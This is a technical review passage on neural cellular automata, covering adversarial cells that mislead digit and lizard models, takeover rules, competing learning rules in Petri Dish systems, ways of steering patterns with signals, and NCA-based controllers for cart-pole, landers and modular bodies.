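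The attack often worked even when only 1% of the cells were adversarial. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 1% would be about eight cells if a digit filled the whole image, and one or two if its strokes covered 100 to 200 pixels.

Randazzo and colleagues show these results in videos and give no success rates, so "often" could mean just over half the digits or nearly all of them. They also didn't look for the most damaging positions, though one well-placed cell might do more harm than several randomly placed ones. They point out that research on influence maximization, the problem of choosing which members of a network an advertiser or a rumor should reach first, could help find these positions.

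In another test, they inserted the adversarial cells at step 200 and removed them at step 400. Most digits then returned to the correct label, so their false label had depended on continued signals from the adversarial cells. Other digits kept a wrong label. The classifier may have mislabeled some of these even without the adversarial cells, but in the rest, the host cells seem to have entered a state that they then maintained by themselves.

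### The lizard is harder to change

The researchers then attacked the lizard model, using the same method and two new targets: a lizard without a tail and a red lizard.

For the tailless lizard, each cell outside the tail had a 10% chance of being adversarial, and the tail contained only hosts. The adversarial cells therefore had to remove the tail without being in it. Training took many more rounds than for the digits, and the result depended on where the adversarial cells were. Across the six runs in the video, the tail sometimes disappeared and sometimes only shrank, and sometimes the whole pattern became unstable.

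When adversarial cells made up 10% of the lizard, they failed to recolor it and had no effect on the hosts. The researchers raised the share of adversarial cells until the attack worked, at 60%. In a lizard of about 500 living cells, that is about 300 adversarial cells and 200 hosts.

A lizard with that many adversarial cells can look red even if no host changes, because the adversarial cells can color themselves. Randazzo and colleagues therefore hid the adversarial cells at step 500 and found a handful of red hosts among the 200. This shows that neighbors can push a host into a color that its own target doesn't contain, but the effect is much smaller than in a digit where nearly all the hosts change their label. The red pattern also became very unstable in runs longer than those used in training, and it was unstable when only 20% to 30% of the cells were adversarial.

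Changing the state of every cell at once altered the lizard more reliably, but that method doesn't use adversarial cells.

### Are cells that may have to change their answer easier to mislead?

Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the digit cells are easier to mislead because they must always be ready to change their label. If a 1 turns into a 7, for example, a cell in the unchanged lower stroke can learn this only from signals that other cells pass along. Lizard cells never have to respond to such a change, because the lizard never has to become something else. The researchers therefore describe the digit cells as more "trusting" of long-distance signals. They also suspect that a growing NCA trained on several pictures would be easier to attack than the lizard model.

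The idea is plausible, but the two experiments differ in other ways that could explain the result. The digit cells had already learned to give the label 8 as one of ten answers, whereas the lizard cells had never learned to build a red or tailless lizard. Switching a group to a behavior it has already learned may be easier than creating a new one. Under either explanation, an NCA that has learned several pictures would be easier to attack, so testing one wouldn't show which explanation is right.

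The shape the cells form could matter too. Signals in a digit travel along narrow strokes, where a single adversarial cell may touch most of the cells that carry them. In the lizard's broad body, signals can go around an adversarial cell. The digit attack also tries to make every cell give the same answer, while removing the lizard's tail requires some cells to die and the rest to carry on.

No one seems to have tested the hypothesis. A good test would change only how readily the cells switch labels. A researcher could train ten digit classifiers with the usual digit swaps and ten without them, then train new adversarial cells against each one. All twenty would have the same ten labels and the same narrow strokes. If the classifiers trained with swaps were clearly easier to turn to 8, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis.

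Spitznagel and Keuper's emoji models would allow a similar test for growing patterns. An attacker could try to turn one emoji into another in models trained with and without target switching.

### When the new cells can multiply

Adversarial cells in the 2021 experiments stay where the researchers put them. Cavuoti, Sacco and colleagues, in *Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata* (2022), let them spread, so that an attack could start with far fewer cells. Their model gives each cell two alpha channels, one for each rule, and adds several restrictions:

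- A mature cell belongs to only one of the rules.
- New cells can grow only next to mature cells of their own kind.
- If both kinds are growing into the same place, the cell there follows the average of the two rules.
- Each rule perceives only the sum of the two alpha values, so a cell can't directly read which kind its neighbors are.
- Each rule can change only its own alpha channel.

Because of the last restriction, an adversarial cell can kill a host cell only by producing signals that make the host's own rule lower the host's alpha until it dies. Adversarial cells can then grow into the empty space.

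At first this never happened. Cavuoti and colleagues trained the new rule to produce the target picture, and the adversarial cells left the hosts in place. Takeover began only after the researchers added a penalty for surviving hosts:

L = L_target + λ · N_old

L_target measures the distance from the target picture, N_old stands for the number of hosts left, and λ sets the weight given to N_old. In practice, N_old was the sum of the hosts' alpha values, because a count of cells has no useful gradient.

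The penalty meant that killing hosts quickly could lower the loss more than drawing an accurate picture. Measuring the loss only late in the run might have let the rule destroy the picture and rebuild it before the measurement. The researchers instead added up the loss over many steps and changed the weights of the two terms during the run.

With this loss, a 2 × 2 patch at a random place in the pattern, less than 1% of a 500-cell lizard, was enough to take over a finished lizard and turn it red. Other patches removed the lizard's tail or turned a bug into a butterfly. Changing the shape was harder than changing the color, because the adversarial cells had to spread through the tail before removing it.

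These results are consistent with the 2021 failure to recolor the lizard with 10% adversarial cells. The earlier attack had to turn hosts red, but here the hosts only had to die. Once they are gone, an ordinary NCA trained to make a red lizard produces the picture. The results also don't show that rival rules spread on their own, because the new cells replaced the hosts only when the researchers explicitly rewarded removing them.

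### Taking over before the pattern decays

Some takeovers do not harm the pattern. Cavuoti and colleagues also started with three growth-only NCAs, whose pictures fall apart after a while, and trained adversarial cells to replace the host cells and preserve the picture. They inserted the adversarial cells at step 60, when the picture was complete.

| Pattern | What happens without new cells | Steps left after step 60 | New cells used at the start |
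|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | Decays at about step 200 | 140 | A 3 × 3 square |
| Butterfly | Vanishes at about step 120 | 60 | 3% of cells |
| Firework | Explodes at about step 140 | 80 | About 50% of cells |

Cavuoti and colleagues propose that a takeover needs fewer new cells when those cells have more time. The lizard fits this, but the butterfly and the firework don't, because the butterfly leaves less time and needed far fewer new cells. How a pattern fails may matter more than when. The butterfly's hosts die by themselves, and the new cells take over just as the hosts vanish, whereas the firework's hosts spread out of control and compete with the new cells for space. Cavuoti and colleagues also mention this explosion as a reason the firework needed so many new cells. The percentages are the lowest at which they got training to work, so a better training method might need fewer cells.

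They also tested how different the new rule has to be. For the red lizard, they added a penalty on the size of the difference between the two rules' parameters:

L = L_target + λ₁ · N_old + λ₂ · |w_new − w_old|²

With this penalty, training found a takeover rule with parameters close to the host's, even when it started from random values. The parameters had to differ more when the takeover started with fewer cells. A modest change in parameters can therefore turn a host rule into one that kills hosts, so anyone who checks cells by comparing their parameters with the original would have to look for small differences.

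### Rival rules that keep learning

Hosts with frozen rules can't learn from an attack. In *Petri Dish NCA* (2025), by Zhang, Risi and Darlow of Sakana AI, every rule keeps learning while the grid runs, so each is both attacker and defender.

Up to 15 rules share a grid of 256 × 256 cells. A cell's state has attack channels, defense channels and hidden channels. At each step, every rule that is alive in or next to a cell proposes a change to that cell, and the program compares the proposals. With two rules, A and B, and a fixed background that also makes proposals, the calculation for A is

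strength of A = sim(attack of A, defense of B) + sim(attack of A, defense of background)

share of A = e^(strength of A) / (the sum of e^strength over all competitors)

loss of A = −ln(the sum of A's shares over the whole grid)

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Ignoring the background, if A has strength 1.0 and B has strength 0.2, A's share is 0.69 and B's is 0.31. The cell's new state mixes the proposals in these proportions. In this system, a rule dies out in a cell if its share there falls below 0.4, so B would die out in this one. Every few steps, the program adjusts each rule's parameters to lower its loss, which falls as the rule gains territory.

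Zhang and colleagues recorded how much territory each rule held over time. They also saw spiral waves and pairs of rules whose territories grew and shrank together, which they interpret as signs of cooperation. Sakana AI's web page about the work, *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata*, goes further and lists "spontaneous cooperation" among the behaviors the system allows.

The cooperation is an interpretation of the measured territory curves. The grid has a fixed size, so when one group of rules gains ground, the others lose it together. Their curves would then move in step even if they did nothing for each other. A better test would be to remove one member of a pair and check whether the other does worse.

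Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had trouble reproducing such rich behavior. In *Evolving Many Worlds*, they ran the original program with its default settings and got structureless noise. They report that these systems often freeze, turn into noise or end with one rule controlling the grid. To counter this, they ran 30 grids side by side and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring quarter with altered copies of the best. A grid scored well if it behaved differently from earlier grids and looked different from the others.

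They then measured coexistence in grids with seven rules. The mix of rules had an average entropy of about 2.3 bits, or 82% of the value for seven equal shares, and several rules were present in every frame. These measurements are better evidence of coexistence than selected images, but the researchers had selected the grids for variety. The results therefore show that lasting coexistence is possible in this kind of system, but are weak evidence of how often it would arise without selection.

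### Does learning keep the rivals in balance?

Darlow's *Digital Ecosystems* (2026) is a browser version of the Petri dish system in which users can draw walls, erase cells and change settings during a run. Five rules, which Darlow calls species, compete in the examples. Sakana AI's announcement page, also titled *Digital Ecosystems*, claims that learning during the run stabilizes the whole system, but gives no measurements.

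The program has other features that keep the species in balance. Its loss function favors the weakest species and rewards equal populations. If a species almost dies out, the program plants five new cells of it. Darlow acknowledges that this outside support helps the species coexist, and that only switching off the replanting would show whether they could coexist alone. When Darlow erased part of a wall, the nearest species quickly spread into the gap, and the others later pushed it back. Darlow attributes this recovery to the balancing terms in the loss function.

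One of Darlow's comparisons also suggests that learning can upset the balance. Darlow started each run from the same saved state, tried three common methods of adjusting the parameters in both small and large steps, and counted each species' cells.

| Method | Small adjustments | Large adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Stable territories | Stable territories |
| Gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of earlier adjustments | Species take turns at dominating | One species stays locked out |
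| Adam, which scales adjustments by the size of recent gradients | One species' territory swings about ninefold | One species briefly holds about 75% of the grid |

All six runs involve learning, but only the two with plain gradient descent are calm. Each is a single run, and rerunning the program doesn't reproduce it exactly. In two reruns from one saved state, roughly 26% of the cells had different owners after only 94 steps, mostly at contested borders. Darlow considers the reported effects much larger than this noise. Testing Sakana AI's claim would require comparing many runs with learning on and off, with the balancing terms and the replanting removed from both.

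Cooperation has the same status here as in the earlier system. Darlow lowered the threshold for survival after the species had formed clear territories, and some neighboring pairs began to share zones in checkerboard patterns. A fresh run at the lower threshold reached similar sharing by about step 1,500, so the sharing didn't depend on the earlier territories. Darlow describes the observations as qualitative and exploratory. The loss rewards equal populations, which may directly cause some of the sharing.

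### What would a defense look like?

None of these experiments measures whether hosts that keep learning resist a trained intruder better than frozen ones. No one seems to have published a tested defense against trained adversarial cells in an NCA.

Researchers have tested NCAs and related models against many milder faults. Etcheverry and colleagues added random noise while their trained rules solved puzzles, and performance improved. Miotti and colleagues permanently disabled a large group of cells in their logic-gate model, and the damage stayed contained. The mixed codes that Singh used in training protect against a fixed mismatch between cells. These faults don't adapt to the host rule, whereas training selects the signals to which the hosts respond most strongly.

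Engineers have studied hostile members in networks of communicating machines for longer. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012) analyzes a protocol that lets the normal members agree using only local information, provided the number of malicious members is limited and the network has enough of the right connections. Its malicious members send the same message to all their neighbors, as an adversarial cell does, because all the cell's neighbors read the same state. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) applies a local filter to groups of AI agents with malicious members.

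A typical filter of this kind ignores the most extreme values. If a member receives 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 9.0, it drops the highest and the lowest and averages the other two. NCA cells could use a similar filter on their neighbors' channels, but the digit task shows two difficulties. Where a stroke is one cell wide, every signal between its two ends passes through each cell along it, so a single adversarial cell can block or falsify all signals whatever rule the hosts use. In wider strokes, the first signal that a 1 has become a 7 may reach a cell through only one or two neighbors, and a filter that rejects unusual signals could reject it. Randazzo and colleagues describe the same trade-off between checking messages and staying flexible.

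Another option is to train the hosts and the adversarial cells in turn, so that each improves against the other. Randazzo and colleagues took inspiration from generative adversarial networks, which usually train both sides, but they kept the hosts frozen. Anyone who trains both would then have to freeze the improved hosts and train new adversarial cells against them, because hosts that resist the attackers used in training might still fail against new ones.

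## Can the collective be steered without retraining its cells?

The rule that grows the lizard has a single target. To get a different result, a designer can retrain the rule, or keep its parameters fixed and send the cells a signal. The signal can enter through the seed, through an input that some or all cells receive during the run, or through a direct change to the cells' states. When the signal enters through the seed or an input, designers normally train the rule and the signal together. When it changes the states directly, they freeze an existing rule and search for a signal that works on it.

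| Where the signal enters | Example | Cells that receive it | Was the rule trained to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | A code for the gecko's legs | One, at the start | Yes |
| Input during the run | A goal or a digit class | Every living cell, at every step | Yes |
| Input during the run | A cue to change color | One, for one step | Yes |
| Cells' states | Multiplication by a matrix | Every living cell, at every step | No |

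### A code in the seed

Stovold (2023), in *Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals*, trained one rule to grow a different picture for each code written into the seed's hidden channels. Four channels were enough to select a heart or a gecko in red, green or blue. In a second model, each of the four channels stood for one leg of a green gecko, and the rule grew all 2^4 = 16 variants.

Only the seed receives the code, so the growing cells have to carry it themselves. To find out how, Stovold grew geckos with all four legs and then cut some off. The wounds closed within 40 to 50 steps, but the gecko often ended up with a different set of legs. A four-legged gecko that has lost a leg looks like the three-legged variant, which is also a trained target. Stovold concludes that the cells rely on the gecko's current shape and keep no separate record of the code. In another experiment, he trained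 a rule to keep a copy of the code in every cell. That rule trained faster but seemed to produce less stable patterns.

Codes absent from training work only sometimes. A rule trained to grow a small heart with code 0 and a large one with code 1 grew a medium heart with code 0.5. But a code halfway between an upright and a rotated heart did not produce a half-rotated heart, and a seed coded for both green and blue grew a purplish gecko.

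Because the code is in the seed, the same rule can grow different patterns on one grid. In *EngramNCA* (2025), each seed carries its own code in private channels and grows into a blue square, a green circle or a red triangle.

### A command to every cell

A code in the seed can't change the target once growth has begun. Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi (2022), in *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, therefore sent the goal throughout the run. In their model, GoalNCA, a small encoder turns the chosen goal into a list of numbers. At every step, the program adds this list to the hidden channels of every living cell before the rule acts:

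h′(t) = h(t) + e(goal)

Here h stands for a cell's hidden channels and e(goal) is the encoded goal. This changes the cells' states, but the researchers trained the encoder and the rule together. They drew patterns from a pool and assigned goals at random, so the rule had to learn to turn one finished pattern into another.

In the first task, the goal was one of ten emojis, and GoalNCA learned to turn any of them into any other. In the second, a salamander had to stay in place or move up, down, left or right at one pixel every eight steps. The encoder for this task is just a table of 32 numbers for each of the five commands. The salamander moves because cells in front of it take on its colors and cells behind it die, while every cell stays in place. A user could steer it for thousands of steps along paths that weren't in its training, on a grid with nine times the area of the training grid.

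Sudhakaran and colleagues show these results in pictures and give no success rates. Spitznagel and Keuper provide better measurements. Their emoji models, which also give every cell the target, scored above 90% after the target changed.

Sudhakaran and colleagues also say that GoalNCA keeps working when only some of the cells receive the goal, but their test instead varied the share of cells that update at each step, which was 100% in training. At 75%, the salamander still moved and kept its rough shape. At 25% to 50%, it lost some of its shape and moved only slightly.

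A cell skipped at one step can still act on the goal at the next. Even if each cell has only a 25% chance of updating at each step, the chance that it goes ten steps without an update is 0.75^10, or about 6%. The test therefore shows some tolerance for delay. To show that a minority of informed cells can lead the others, a test would need a fixed group of cells that never receive the goal.

### Ten digits from one seed

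*Conditional Morphogenesis*, by Ali Sakour, grows all ten digits from the same seed. A class signal of ten numbers specifies which digit to grow, with a 1 for the desired digit and a 0 for each of the others. Every cell receives this signal at every step, along with what it perceives. LeNet-5, a standard digit classifier, identified 96.3% of 1,000 grown digits as intended. The main error was reading a 1 as an 8, which happened with about 30% of the 1s. If the ten digits were equally common in the test, that accounts for about 30 of the 37 errors.

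Sakour then deleted half of the active pixels from finished digits. After 48 steps the digits looked almost fully restored, although training had included neither damage nor a pool of earlier states. Sakour shows the repair in a figure but reports no error measurement for it.

This repair is easier than regrowing a lizard's leg because the gaps are scattered and the class signal stays on, so the cells don't need to store which digit they were forming. Stovold's geckos had no continuing signal and often regrew the wrong legs.

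The digits may also be less stable than Sakour suggests. The mean squared difference between the pictures at steps 64 and 128 was 0.0297, which he considers low. Its square root is about 0.17, a noticeable change on a color scale from 0 to 1, especially since most of an MNIST image is blank. Sakour reports no test in which the class signal changes during a run, so it is unknown whether a finished 3 would turn into an 8 if the signal changed.

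The signal can also select a texture. In *Multi-Texture Synthesis through Signal Responsive Neural Cellular Automata*, Catrina, Plajer and Băicoianu (2024) put a code in every cell's state and found that intermediate codes could blend the textures.

### A cue to one cell

Stovold also trained a heart and a gecko to change color in response to a much smaller signal. He added a seventeenth channel that the rule can read but not change. It stays at 0 everywhere until the program sets it to 1 in one cell for one step. All the other cells have to respond to what reaches them through their neighbors.

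An early version turned from green to red and back, then stopped responding to signals. The second green pattern looked like the first, but its hidden state must have been different. Stovold solved this by returning patterns to the training pool and signaling them again in later rounds. The final rule switched repeatedly, and in an informal test it responded to as many as 28 signals.

He also moved the signal around within a small region during training. The pattern usually took longer to respond to signals outside that region, and it didn't respond at all if the signal was too far away.

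After the cue ends, the cells themselves have to store their current color. In the later study by Stovold and colleagues, erasing the middle of a blue gecko made it grow back green.

### Does it matter when the signal arrives?

*Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation* (Montero, Najarro and colleagues, 2026) compares GoalNCA with a model that receives all its guidance at the start. In that model, a second network fills the grid with a rough color pattern, different for each target, and the cells develop the final picture from it. The researchers trained three versions with each cell updating 75% of the time, then lowered that rate to as little as 25%. The pre-patterned model lost little accuracy, while GoalNCA deteriorated quickly. When trained with every cell updating, both models did much worse once updates became unreliable.

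Montero and colleagues attribute the difference to where positional information comes from. The pre-pattern gives different cells different starting values, whereas GoalNCA sends the same list to every cell. GoalNCA's cells must therefore determine their positions by passing signals, which becomes harder when cells often skip updates.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the signal's timing, because the pre-patterned model also gets more information about position and runs for fewer steps (16 to 32, against 48 to 64 for GoalNCA). A fairer test would give both models the same spatial pattern, one only at the start and the other throughout the run.

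The pre-pattern also helped the model store multiple targets. The pre-patterned model has about 1,400 parameters, compared with GoalNCA's 1,500, yet it lost less accuracy as the number of targets rose from 1 to 16. But it can't take new commands once a run has started, which GoalNCA was built to do.

### Multiplying every cell's state

All these rules were trained with the signals they receive. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, the 2021 study that inserted adversarial cells, also tested whether a signal could steer a lizard whose rule had never been trained to respond to one. The researchers froze the rule and trained only a 16 × 16 matrix A. At every step, the program multiplies the 16 channels of every living cell by this matrix:

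s′ = A · s

The matrix is symmetric, so it has 136 independent numbers. Training started with the identity matrix I, which leaves every state unchanged. The six targets were a red lizard, a blue lizard, and lizards missing a tail, various limbs or a head.

The researchers chose multiplication because adding the same number at every step would usually push a channel toward infinity. Repeatedly multiplying by a number below 1 can shrink an unwanted value toward zero. They also limited every channel to between −3 and 3, which helped keep the pattern stable.

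The matrices worked on both seeds and grown lizards. They produced the red lizard, which adversarial cells had failed to produce when they made up 10% of the pattern. The headless lizard was the least successful because it also lost other details, including the white markings on its back. Randazzo and colleagues suspect that the matrix suppressed a combination of channels that the cells used for both the head and the markings. The results are shown in videos, again without success rates.

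### Turning the change up and down

A trained matrix can also serve as a dial:

A_k = kA + (1 − k)I

At k = 1 this is the trained matrix, and at k = 0 it has no effect. Suppose a cell has only two channels, with values of 0.6 and 0.2, and training has found

A = [0.9 0.1; 0.1 0.9]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first new value is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the second is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. The sum is still 0.8, but the difference has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.32. At other settings, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − 0.2k. The table shows what happens if the update rule itself makes no changes.

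| k | Values after one step | Difference multiplied by | Difference after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 and 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 and 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.60 and 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.64 and 0.16 | 1.2 | 2.48 |

If the cells needed this difference to maintain a tail, positive values of k would weaken the tail and negative values would strengthen it. In the real lizard, the tail did fade out as k rose from 0 to 1, and it grew longer than the original when k was negative, but at more extreme values the pattern became unstable and spread without limit. One reason may be that, as in the example, a change that shrinks a value at positive k amplifies it at negative k, and the amplification builds up with every step. The effect is harder to predict in the real lizard because the frozen rule also responds at every step.

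Two trained matrices, A and B, can be combined in a similar way:

C = k_A · A + k_B · B + (1 − k_A − k_B)I

Randazzo and colleagues combined the matrix that removes the lizard's tail with the one that removes its legs, using a value k to set the strength of each. When the two k values added up to 1, the picture changed largely as intended, but the whole lizard began to move vertically. With both at full strength, the combined matrix is A + B − I, where A and B are the two original matrices and I is the identity. The picture was again almost as desired, but the lizard still moved.

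The formula should work best if both matrices stretch or shrink the same combinations of channels. Nothing ensures this when the matrices were trained separately, and each was tested only by itself during training. Combining them can therefore cause side effects that neither causes alone.

When the researchers stopped applying the matrix at step 500, the lizard recovered its original form, and the change returned when they reapplied it. The matrix had kept the lizard away from its usual attractor but had not created a lasting new one. Randazzo and colleagues think the lizard's ability to regenerate is part of the reason, since it may undo a deliberate change just as it repairs damage.

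### Rotating the cells' sensors

A designer can also steer an NCA by changing what its cells perceive, as Mordvintsev and colleagues did when they rotated the lizard by rotating its Sobel filters. If g_x and g_y are the usual horizontal and vertical readings, rotating the filters by an angle θ gives

p_x = g_x · cos θ + g_y · sin θ

p_y = g_y · cos θ − g_x · sin θ

Rotating the filters by 90° gives the rule the vertical reading where it normally receives the horizontal one. The seed is a single cell with no direction of its own, so the cells get their direction only from the filters. Rotating all the filters by the same angle therefore rotates the whole growth process with them.

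In the 2020 model, the designer sets the angle of the cells' filters from outside. In their later steerable model, Randazzo and colleagues let each cell turn its own filters by changing an angle stored in its state. They grew a lizard from two seeds of different colors and always trained with the pair in the same position. When they rotated the pair by 30°, 170° or 280° after training, the lizard grew at the corresponding angle, without the designer setting the cells' angles directly. Those angles started out random and gradually lined up as the growth from the two seeds met.

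Rotation serves as a useful command in one system, but other designers want cells to ignore it. *A Rotation-Invariant Embedded Platform for (Neural) Cellular Automata* (2025) describes physical cells that a user can turn by hand. Training includes rotated perceptions so that the rule works whichever way a cell faces.

### A small change to the rule

The alternative to sending a signal is to adjust the rule itself. *On Growth and Form, and Function* (Hartl, Montero and colleagues, 2026) froze a rule's 12,416 parameters and trained a small correction to its weights for each direction in which the fish is stretched. Each correction uses 320 numbers, 2.6% of the rule's parameter count. Scaling a correction up or down changes the fish's width or height, and can produce sizes absent from training.

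The same corrections also resized a lizard and a fire extinguisher without further training. This worked because all the patterns used the same underlying rule, plus a correction for each picture. Hartl and colleagues do not expect the corrections to transfer between independently trained rules, which can use their channels quite differently. They also looked for a correction that would make non-regenerating NCAs regenerate, but their first attempts did not generalize.

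This approach involves some retraining, but only once for each kind of change. The correction becomes part of the rule that every cell runs, whereas the matrix acts on the cells' states from outside.

### Following commands and resisting false ones

A steerable pattern has to change when it receives a legitimate signal and stay the same when it receives a false one. The design of the input affects how hard this is. GoalNCA adds the goal to hidden channels that the cells also use for other purposes, so a cell cannot directly separate the goal's contribution to a value from that of earlier updates.

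Stovold's read-only channel is harder to forge, because no cell can write to it. But only one cell reads the color cue directly. The others respond to ordinary messages from their neighbors, which an adversarial cell might imitate. Sakour's digit cells all read the class signal directly at every step, so an adversarial cell would have to override it. This should make the digits harder to change than the gecko's color, though no one seems to have tested this.

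None of these experiments tests whether the same model can both follow legitimate signals and resist false ones. Sudhakaran and colleagues tested skipped updates but not false commands. Stovold's gecko didn't respond to signals that were too far away, but it wouldn't have responded to a legitimate signal from the same place either. The matrix experiment shows that a lizard can recover after an unwanted signal stops, but not that it can resist one while it lasts. The attacks on digit classifiers didn't test whether the hosts could still respond to a real change of digit.

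Randazzo and colleagues argue that the two aims conflict when cells merge many signals, because it becomes hard to identify where each signal came from. A researcher could measure this conflict with GoalNCA's ten emojis. One test would change the goal and count how often the pattern reaches the new target within 100 steps. Another would keep the goal fixed, add trained adversarial cells, and count how often the emoji changes anyway. Repeating both tests on models trained with false messages would show whether better resistance makes the cells slower to follow real commands. Each model would again need its own newly trained adversarial cells.

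## Can one shared rule control a robot or assemble a body?

A lizard pattern has a correct color for every pixel, so the training program can compare each cell with a target. A robot's designer may know that a pole should stay upright, but usually doesn't know what each motor should do at every moment. Sensors and motors also sit at particular cells, so information has to travel from the sensors to the motors. Each action changes what the sensors measure next, so one mistake can make later decisions harder.

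### Balancing a pole with a grid of cells

In *Towards self-organized control*, Variengien, Pontes-Filho and colleagues (2021) trained an NCA on cart-pole, a standard test in which a cart on a track must keep a hinged pole upright. The controller receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and pushes the cart left or right. A run ends when the pole falls or the cart hits a wall.

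The grid has 32 × 32 cells with six channels each. Eight input cells form an octagon, and two output cells lie near its center. Each of the four observations goes to two input cells, which was meant to make the controller more robust. A decision takes four stages:

1. The program writes the observations into the input cells, whose states the rule cannot change.
2. The other cells apply the rule for 50 to 60 steps, skipping half their updates at random, and signals spread through the grid.
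3. The program reads one channel of the two output cells, one for each direction, and pushes the cart in the direction with the higher value.
4. The cart and pole move, and the program writes in the new observations. The rest of the grid keeps its state.

Each run starts with random numbers in the grid. Over roughly the first 50 steps, the cells settle into a spatial pattern that lasts for the rest of the run, with smaller changes that follow the motion of the cart and pole. Three separately trained rules produced quite different patterns.

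### Training without a target for each action

Each output value is an estimate of the future reward for pushing in that direction. A turn earns 1 if the cart is in the center of the track, less toward the ends, and −100 if the run ends. Deep Q-learning, a common way to train controllers, uses the NCA's estimate for the next turn to construct a target for this one:

y = r + γ · (the higher of the two outputs at the next turn)

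loss = (y − the output for the chosen push)²

Here r is the reward and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose γ is 0.9, the reward for a push is 1, and the higher output at the next turn is 8. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. If the NCA's estimate was 7, the loss is 1.44, and the program sends this error back through the 50 to 60 steps that led to the estimate.

At first the outputs stayed constant whatever the inputs were. Variengien and colleagues suspected that the error signal shrank too much as it passed back through so many steps. They fixed this by first training both outputs to compute the average of the inputs, which forces the rule to carry information across the grid. They then trained the rule on cart-pole, using a pool of stored grids and a pool of cart-pole situations. In half of the stored grids, they replaced circles of cells with random numbers.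 The finished rule has 1,854 parameters.

### Repair with a deadline

The table shows how many turns the pole stayed up, averaged over 100 runs of one trained model. In some tests, the program also added noise to every update.

| | No damage | Damage just after new observations | Damage at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 13,273 | 2,598 | 392 |
| Noise | 1,296 | 740 | 346 |

When damage comes just after new observations, the cells have at least 50 steps to recover before the program reads the outputs, as in training. When damage can come at any step, it can also come right before the reading. Damage at any step was only half as frequent in these tests, yet the noise-free score was 85% lower. A lizard can take 100 steps to regrow a leg without consequences, but a controller has to act on time, and a damaged output can make the push random.

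Noise is harmful for a related reason. When the pole is nearly balanced, pushing left and then right works about as well as the reverse, so the two outputs are almost equal and a little noise can change which one is larger.

Variengien and colleagues also turned input cells into ordinary cells, one at a time, which they had not done in training. These tests included damage and noise, so the baseline score is 740. Removing either cell for the cart's position left the score at about 814. Removing one of the cells for the pole's angle left it at 925, but removing the other cut it to 54. Both cells received the same observation, but the rule depended on only one of them. The least important input cells were on the right side of the grid. The researchers suspect that the rule mainly passes information to the right, so signals from those cells had little effect on the outputs.

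### A lander whose cells all receive the observations

*BraiNCA* (Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin, 2026) uses a different design to land a simulated spacecraft. The program sends all eight observations to every cell, along with the cell's position and the previous action. The grid has four zones, one for each thruster command and one for doing nothing. After three steps, the program combines the cells' outputs within each zone and uses the results to choose an action. Three steps are too few for a signal to cross even one zone by passing between neighboring cells, but every cell receives the observations directly.

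Pio-Lopez and colleagues trained each of four designs more than 1,200 times. The plain grid succeeded in 84.3% of runs, and a T-shaped arrangement of the zones in 88.4%. Adding long-range links between zones lowered the plain grid's success rate to 77.4%, although similar links had sped up training on a pattern-growing task. They suggest that the simple layout of the links may have caused the drop.

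They call the better designs more "robust", meaning only that training succeeded more often. They didn't damage the cells of a trained controller. A training run counted as successful once it reached the required score in a single evaluation landing, so some successes may have been lucky.

### Messages along a body

Two older projects shared one network among the parts of a body instead of the cells of a grid. In *Learning to Control Self-Assembling Morphologies*, Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2019) dropped six simulated limbs on the ground. Each limb is a cylinder with a motor at one end. It senses its own motion, what its ends touch and the height of the ground nearby. It can turn its motor, attach another limb or detach itself, so the limbs build their body while learning to use it.

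Linked limbs form a tree, and messages travel from the outermost limbs to the root. Each limb's network receives the sum of the messages from the limbs attached to it, then computes the limb's action and a message to pass on. Huang, Mordatch and Pathak (2020), in *One Policy to Control Them All*, used bodies with fixed shapes and sent messages from the feet and other ends to the torso, then back out. Each limb's motor command is computed during the outward pass.

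In both systems, a message can travel along the whole body before the next action, whereas a message in an NCA takes 11 steps to cross a chain of 12 cells. The limbs compute new messages for every action, while NCA cells have hidden channels that last from step to step. But the limbs have to pass messages in a set order, and one limb has to be the root.

Pathak and colleagues trained the shared network on six limbs and tested it on other numbers of limbs without retraining. The article gives the smaller number as three in one place and four in another.

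| Task | Six limbs | Twelve limbs | Three or four limbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up | 17,518 | 19,796 | 10,839 |
| Moving forward | 8.71 | 5.47 | 6.64 |

The standing score depends on the height of the assembled body. Twelve limbs could form a tower twice as tall as six could, so a 13% gain means the network worked on the larger body but made little use of the extra limbs.

A single network for the whole body has a fixed number of inputs, so it cannot run on a different number of limbs. Pathak and colleagues trained one on a fixed chain of six limbs, and it scored only 5,351 at standing. When they retrained this kind of network for four limbs, it scored 7,356, still below the shared network's score without retraining. They acknowledge that the shared network's advantage comes partly from being easier to train.

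Huang and colleagues made variants of standard two-dimensional walkers, humanoids and cheetahs by removing limbs, and kept 20% of the variants for testing. With two-way messages, the shared network earned high rewards on these unseen bodies. With one-way messages, it couldn't learn to move walkers with two or three limbs, even though it trained on them. The unseen bodies closely resembled the training bodies, so the high rewards are good evidence that the network tolerates missing limbs, but weak evidence that it could control an unfamiliar kind of body.

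For a single body, sharing one network among the limbs brought no clear benefit. An ordinary network trained on one walker scored 3,593, while the shared network scored 3,215 with the torso as root and 3,710 with the left foot as root. The root's messages followed the rhythm of the walker's gait, which Huang and colleagues interpret as central coordination. The root uses the same parameters as every other limb, but all messages between different branches of the body pass through it.

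### Bricks that identify their own shape

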